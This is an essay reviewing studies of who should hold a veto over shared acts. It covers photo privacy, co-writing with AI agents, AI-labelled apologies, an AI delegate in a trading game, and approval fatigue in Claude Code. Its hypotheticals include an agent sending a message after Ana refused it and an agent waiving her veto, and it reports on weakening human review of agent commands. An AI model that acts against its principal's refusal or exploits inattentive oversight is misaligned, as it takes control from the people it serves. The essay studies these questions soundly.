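Everyone in a group photograph has a stake in who sees it, but social networks have usually let the uploader decide. Hu, Ahn and Jorgensen (2013), in *Multiparty Access Control for Online Social Networks*, proposed giving the others a say and built a Facebook application that could apply several rules. Under "full consensus", a viewer gets access only if everyone with a claim to the photo allows it, so each of them has a veto. The application could also follow the majority or let the photo's owner decide alone.

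Hu and colleagues thought full consensus was often too strict. In their example, four people in a photo each allow their own friends to see it. Three of them have many friends in common, but Dave shares none with them, so nobody can see the photo, even though Dave hardly cares who does. The software treats everyone Dave hasn't listed as a friend as refused by him, although he hasn't objected to anyone. A shared agent would create the same deadlock if it treated everything a member hadn't expressly allowed as refused.

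Each person allows or refuses a viewer and rates the photo's sensitivity from 0 to 1. By default, the application gives the viewer access if the share of people who allow it is higher than the average rating. Suppose Dave refuses and rates the photo 1, while the other three allow the viewer and each rate it 0.25. The share is 0.75 and the average rating is about 0.44, so the viewer gets access even though Dave gave the highest possible rating. The owner can also switch to another rule, so any veto lasts only as long as the owner wants. Thirty-five people tried the application and rated it well above Facebook's own controls, but Hu and colleagues didn't ask them to compare the rules.

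Such and Criado (2015), in *Resolving Multi-party Privacy Conflicts in Social Media*, compared vetoes, majority rule and letting the uploader decide who sees a photo. Their 50 participants each viewed ten photos, imagined being a particular person in each one, and chose who should see it. They then read a software message saying that others in the photo disagreed about one viewer, and answered whether they would give way. Vetoes matched the participants' answers most often, followed by majority rule and then the uploader's choice. When someone wanted a photo kept private, the others were often willing to accept that.

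Vetoes were still too strict in some cases. If a photo shows Alice and Bob in front of a monument, Bob might not choose to show it to a distant acquaintance, but he probably wouldn't mind if Alice did. A rule that Such and Criado designed matched the answers best. It estimates how much each person minds based on how few people they would let see the photo and how much the disputed viewer matters to them. A refusal from someone who minds a lot always blocks access. Someone who cares more about sharing overrides a milder refusal, and if nobody minds much, the majority decides.

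This suggests that when an action affects several members, a team could let firm refusals block it and let mild ones be overridden. But the participants answered alone about imagined conflicts, and the test measured what they would concede, not what they thought they were entitled to. Such and Criado also intended their software only to propose a solution, which anyone could reject. Likewise, an agent that guesses Ana doesn't much mind should check with her.

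*Photo Privacy Conflicts in Social Media* (Such, Porter and colleagues, 2017) asked 496 people who had uploaded a disputed photo and 537 "co-owners", mostly people shown in one, about their most recent conflict. Only 4% of the co-owners said anyone had asked them before posting. Just over half were unhappy but never complained. Of these, a third didn't want to upset anyone, and a quarter thought it wasn't worth complaining.

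When co-owners of a photo complained, the uploader removed it in 129 of 257 cases and did nothing in 81. Compromises such as cropping or blurring were rare. Removal settled the conflict every time, so co-owners who complained often got the result a veto would have given them. Uploaders considered 86% of conflicts resolved, compared with 54% for co-owners, partly because uploaders could report only the conflicts they knew about.

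A shared agent therefore shouldn't take a member's silence as strong evidence of consent. If it asks Ana privately before sending her apology, she can refuse without starting an argument. It also can't safely guess who will object, because even uploaders who had thought about the other people beforehand failed to predict their complaints. However, few of the photos showed co-workers, and someone who doesn't want to upset a friend may be even more reluctant to upset a manager.

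The survey also shows how hard it is to decide whom an act concerns. Almost a quarter of the complaints that uploaders described came from people who weren't in the photo. One came from a father whose wife had posted a picture of their child, and another from a man embarrassed by his car's cracked windscreen. Neither man would have had a say if only the people shown in a photo could veto it.

### Who may change shared text

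Wikipedia's culture discourages editors from treating articles as their own. In *What's mine is mine*, Thom-Santelli, Cosley and Gay (2009) interviewed 15 editors who had labelled themselves the "Maintainers" of particular articles, and found strong feelings of ownership. These editors told others that the articles were theirs, marked boundaries and asserted control over the articles for the sake of quality. Because they had volunteered for the role, the interviews can't show how common such feelings are, but they do show that people can feel they own text despite a rule against it.

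For *Territorial Functioning in Collaborative Writing*, Larsen-Ledet and Korsgaard (2019) interviewed co-writers and studied the revision histories of some of their documents. They describe a shared document as a place where people do their work and negotiate over it at the same time. So if an agent shortens Ana's paragraph because Ben asked for a tidier page, Ana may read the cut as criticism that Ben never intended.

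In *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents*, Lehmann, Shauchenka and Buschek (2025) gave 30 people in 14 teams a document editor with shared AI agents for a week. Anyone could create an agent by describing its role and skills, and everyone on the team could use it. The agents could only comment, because earlier research had found that co-writers can take edits as criticism. A person had to accept a suggestion before it changed the text.

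The teams treated an agent's description as its creator's property. In the 13 teams with complete logs, people changed a description 11 times, and the agent's creator made 10 of those changes. One participant disliked the idea of returning to an agent and finding it changed. Yet in most teams, people were happy to use one another's agents. The teams accepted 136 suggestions from agents' replies to comments, and in 48 cases the person who accepted the suggestion had not written the comment. People seem to want control over how their own agent behaves, but not over everything it produces.

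These results can help a team decide how long its agent should wait for an answer. People took about two minutes on average to accept suggestions they had requested themselves, but about an hour when a colleague had requested them. A few very long gaps raised the hour-long average, because members of some teams worked at different times. If Ben requests a change to Ana's section, the agent should expect her to answer much later than he would.

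Agents running set tasks also added 376 comments, and people accepted only 16 suggestions from them. Some participants felt overwhelmed by the number of comments and ignored some of them. Ana might likewise ignore some requests from an agent that asks her about every small edit.

In Lehmann and colleagues' study, nearly a quarter of the participants didn't feel in control of the text, even though no agent could edit it. The study didn't test what happens when an agent directly rewrites someone else's paragraph, which is when a veto would matter most. One team also worried that agents can't take responsibility for mistakes. This worry applies to messages too, since readers may hold the person named in them responsible.

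### How readers judge an AI-assisted apology

A customer who receives an apology in Ana's name is supposed to learn something about Ana from it. In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025) tested how an AI label changes what readers learn about the sender, in two studies with 399 participants in total. In the first, 119 people imagined that they and a friend, John, had organised a neighbourhood event that received harsh criticism. They then read a message in which John either apologised or blamed them. Half of them saw a label stating that AI had helped to write parts of the message.

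The participants rated from 1 to 9 how likely a warm person would be to write such a message, and then how likely a cold person would be to write it. Khadpe and colleagues divided the first rating by the sum of the two. Ratings of 8 for a warm person and 4 for a cold one give a score of 0.67, so the message is some evidence of warmth. A score of 0.5 means the message is not evidence either way.

Readers took a labelled apology as weaker evidence that John was warm, and a labelled accusation as weaker evidence that he was cold. The second study added messages of thanks and boasts. There, the label lowered readers' ratings of the sender's warmth for thanks and apologies but not for boasts and accusations, so readers didn't simply think worse of anyone who used AI.

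If the agent labels the apology as its own work, the apology may therefore help Ana's reputation less than one she wrote herself, though she still admits the fault. So she has a practical reason to refuse the draft and write her own. Without the label, the customer may give her credit for words she didn't choose. However, the participants judged an imagined friend, and a customer who has lost an afternoon's business may care more about the repair than about Ana's warmth.

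Khadpe and colleagues measured judgements of character, not responsibility. They connect their results to earlier work by Hohenstein and Jung, who suggested in 2020 that AI can act as a "moral crumple zone", taking some of the blame that would otherwise fall on a person. But labelling a message as AI-assisted still implies that the sender chose to send it. Readers might judge Ana very differently if they learned that the agent had sent the message after she refused. To find out whom they would blame, researchers would have to tell them who approved the message and who asked for it.

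### What a group may lose by keeping control

Asking people first takes time, and their answers can make a group's results worse. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, measured this in a trading game with 243 people in groups of three. Each player had coloured chips and a private value for each colour. On each turn, one player offered a swap, such as seven red chips for three green, and the other two accepted or declined. Every group played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same AI model. Players could choose not to use the help on any turn.

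| Kind of help | What the AI does | Players who preferred it | Change in the group's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | Suggests a move, which the player can change or reject | 44% | +0.006 |
| Coach | Comments on the player's own move | 15% | +0.026 |
| Delegate | Makes the move, with no veto for the player | 19% | +0.084 |

The remaining 21% preferred no AI. The last column compares each kind of help with earlier groups that had no help. Those groups achieved 0.537 of the largest possible gain, so the delegate's effect is an increase of roughly a sixth. The evidence for this effect is weak, because its *p*-value rose from 0.033 to 0.10 after Zhu and colleagues corrected for making three comparisons.

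Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to a "human filter". Players with an advisor ignored it on almost half of their offers. When they asked it for an offer, they changed it 29% of the time, more often to make the trade smaller than larger. The researchers add that cautious, even swaps may help build trust, which a short game between strangers doesn't reward.

The power to reject suggestions probably isn't the whole explanation. Trades that began with the AI's help were about as common and about as valuable with an advisor (3.20 points) as with a delegate (3.29 points). The larger gap was in trades that players proposed without help, which were worth 2.68 points in advisor games and 3.11 in delegate games. Zhu and colleagues think the delegates' good offers may have improved everyone's trading, but acknowledge that the players who chose to play by hand may have been the more skilled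 ones. Players also had only 60 seconds per offer, and the AI took about ten of them, which left those with an advisor less time to think.

As a compromise, Zhu and colleagues suggest that the AI display its planned move and carry it out unless the user vetoes it within a set period. They haven't yet tested this. They warn that users who feel they must check every move lose much of the benefit of delegating. For Ana, a veto period would suit small edits to a document better than a confession, which she couldn't take back.

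### When people approve almost everything

Programmers who use AI agents answer far more requests than Ana would. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked users for approval before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests, and 62% have at some point turned off the prompts or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

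A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands people are asked to approve are presumably safe. To test people's attention, Anthropic had a research firm pay 1,053 testers to work on code, and the firm replaced one approval request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% once a tester had answered 50 or more requests.

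On these figures, a routine approval is weak evidence that a request is safe. Suppose that one request in a hundred is dangerous, and that people approve 97% of all requests and 86.4% of the dangerous ones. The chance that an approved request is dangerous is then 0.01 × 0.864 ÷ 0.97, or about 0.9%, compared with 1% before review. Users can still veto every command, but using the veto this way hardly makes them safer, and if something goes wrong, the record will show that they agreed.

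Anthropic published the figures to justify replacing most approval requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than real users, so they may have been less careful. Still, the decline over a session is a concern for any team that plans to ask its members about every action.

People do push back when a request gives them more to consider. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them before it starts work, though some of them probably want a better plan rather than an end to the work. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who lets the agent do all his coding without asking him, but checks each item when it reviews colleagues' code on his behalf. This is one customer's story in the company's promotional material, but it fits the case for reserving vetoes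 for actions that represent a person to others.

Ana would probably read a request to post a confession in her name more carefully than her fiftieth request of the day to approve a shell command, but she may not if it looks like 49 others about calendar changes and typing errors. A team can make important requests easier to notice by dropping the trivial ones and by showing the full message instead of a general question about whether the agent may continue. Saved approvals, which Claude Tag offers for a member's own tools, also reduce the number of requests, but Ana's saved approval for routine replies shouldn't cover an apology.

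### Meddling and waiving outside the theory

These studies don't show how common the meddlesome preferences behind Sen's theorem are, because none asked participants to rank whole outcomes. Co-writers mostly left one another's agents alone, which suggests they had little desire to meddle. Among the people who complained about photos they weren't in, the father and the car owner each had something of their own at stake, so their complaints are not clear examples of meddling.

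The photo conflicts also differ from Ana and Ben's because people disagreed about a single photo, whereas Ana and Ben each want the other to do something they would rather not do themselves. The photo studies therefore help a team decide who should have a say over one joint act, but they don't show how often separate vetoes leave everyone worse off.

The trading game is a closer match because each player's choices affected the others. Players kept control even though their groups might have gained more by delegating, which resembles the loss when Ana and Ben both refuse. But Ana refuses because she does better that way whatever Ben does, whereas players who turned down the delegate may have reduced their own winnings as well as the group's. Many of those who preferred the advisor said they valued control, and some who wanted no AI said they didn't trust it.

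This poses a difficulty for Gibbard's waiver, under which people give up a right whenever using it would leave them no better off. Under the theory, a veto matters only for the outcomes it can secure, but some people seem to value being the one who decides. If an agent waives Ana's veto to get her a better result, she may still feel that she has lost something by not deciding herself.

People sometimes give way when asked. Participants in Such and Criado's study did so more readily when they minded less, which fits Chang's argument that people give up a right when something else matters more to them. But nobody offered the participants anything in return, so their answers don't show whether people would accept a bargain such as "I'll confess if you do".

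Ana might let a message go because she doesn't mind it, because she is afraid of annoying Ben, or because she has stopped reading the requests. All three look the same in the agent's log, so a waived veto doesn't show that sheweighed the consequences. A team could check for inattention by occasionally planting an obviously wrong draft and counting how many members catch it. The testers in Anthropic's study didn't know what it was measuring, but a team should probably tell its members in advance that such drafts will appear. Finding out whether Ana is afraid of annoying Ben would take a private conversation with her.
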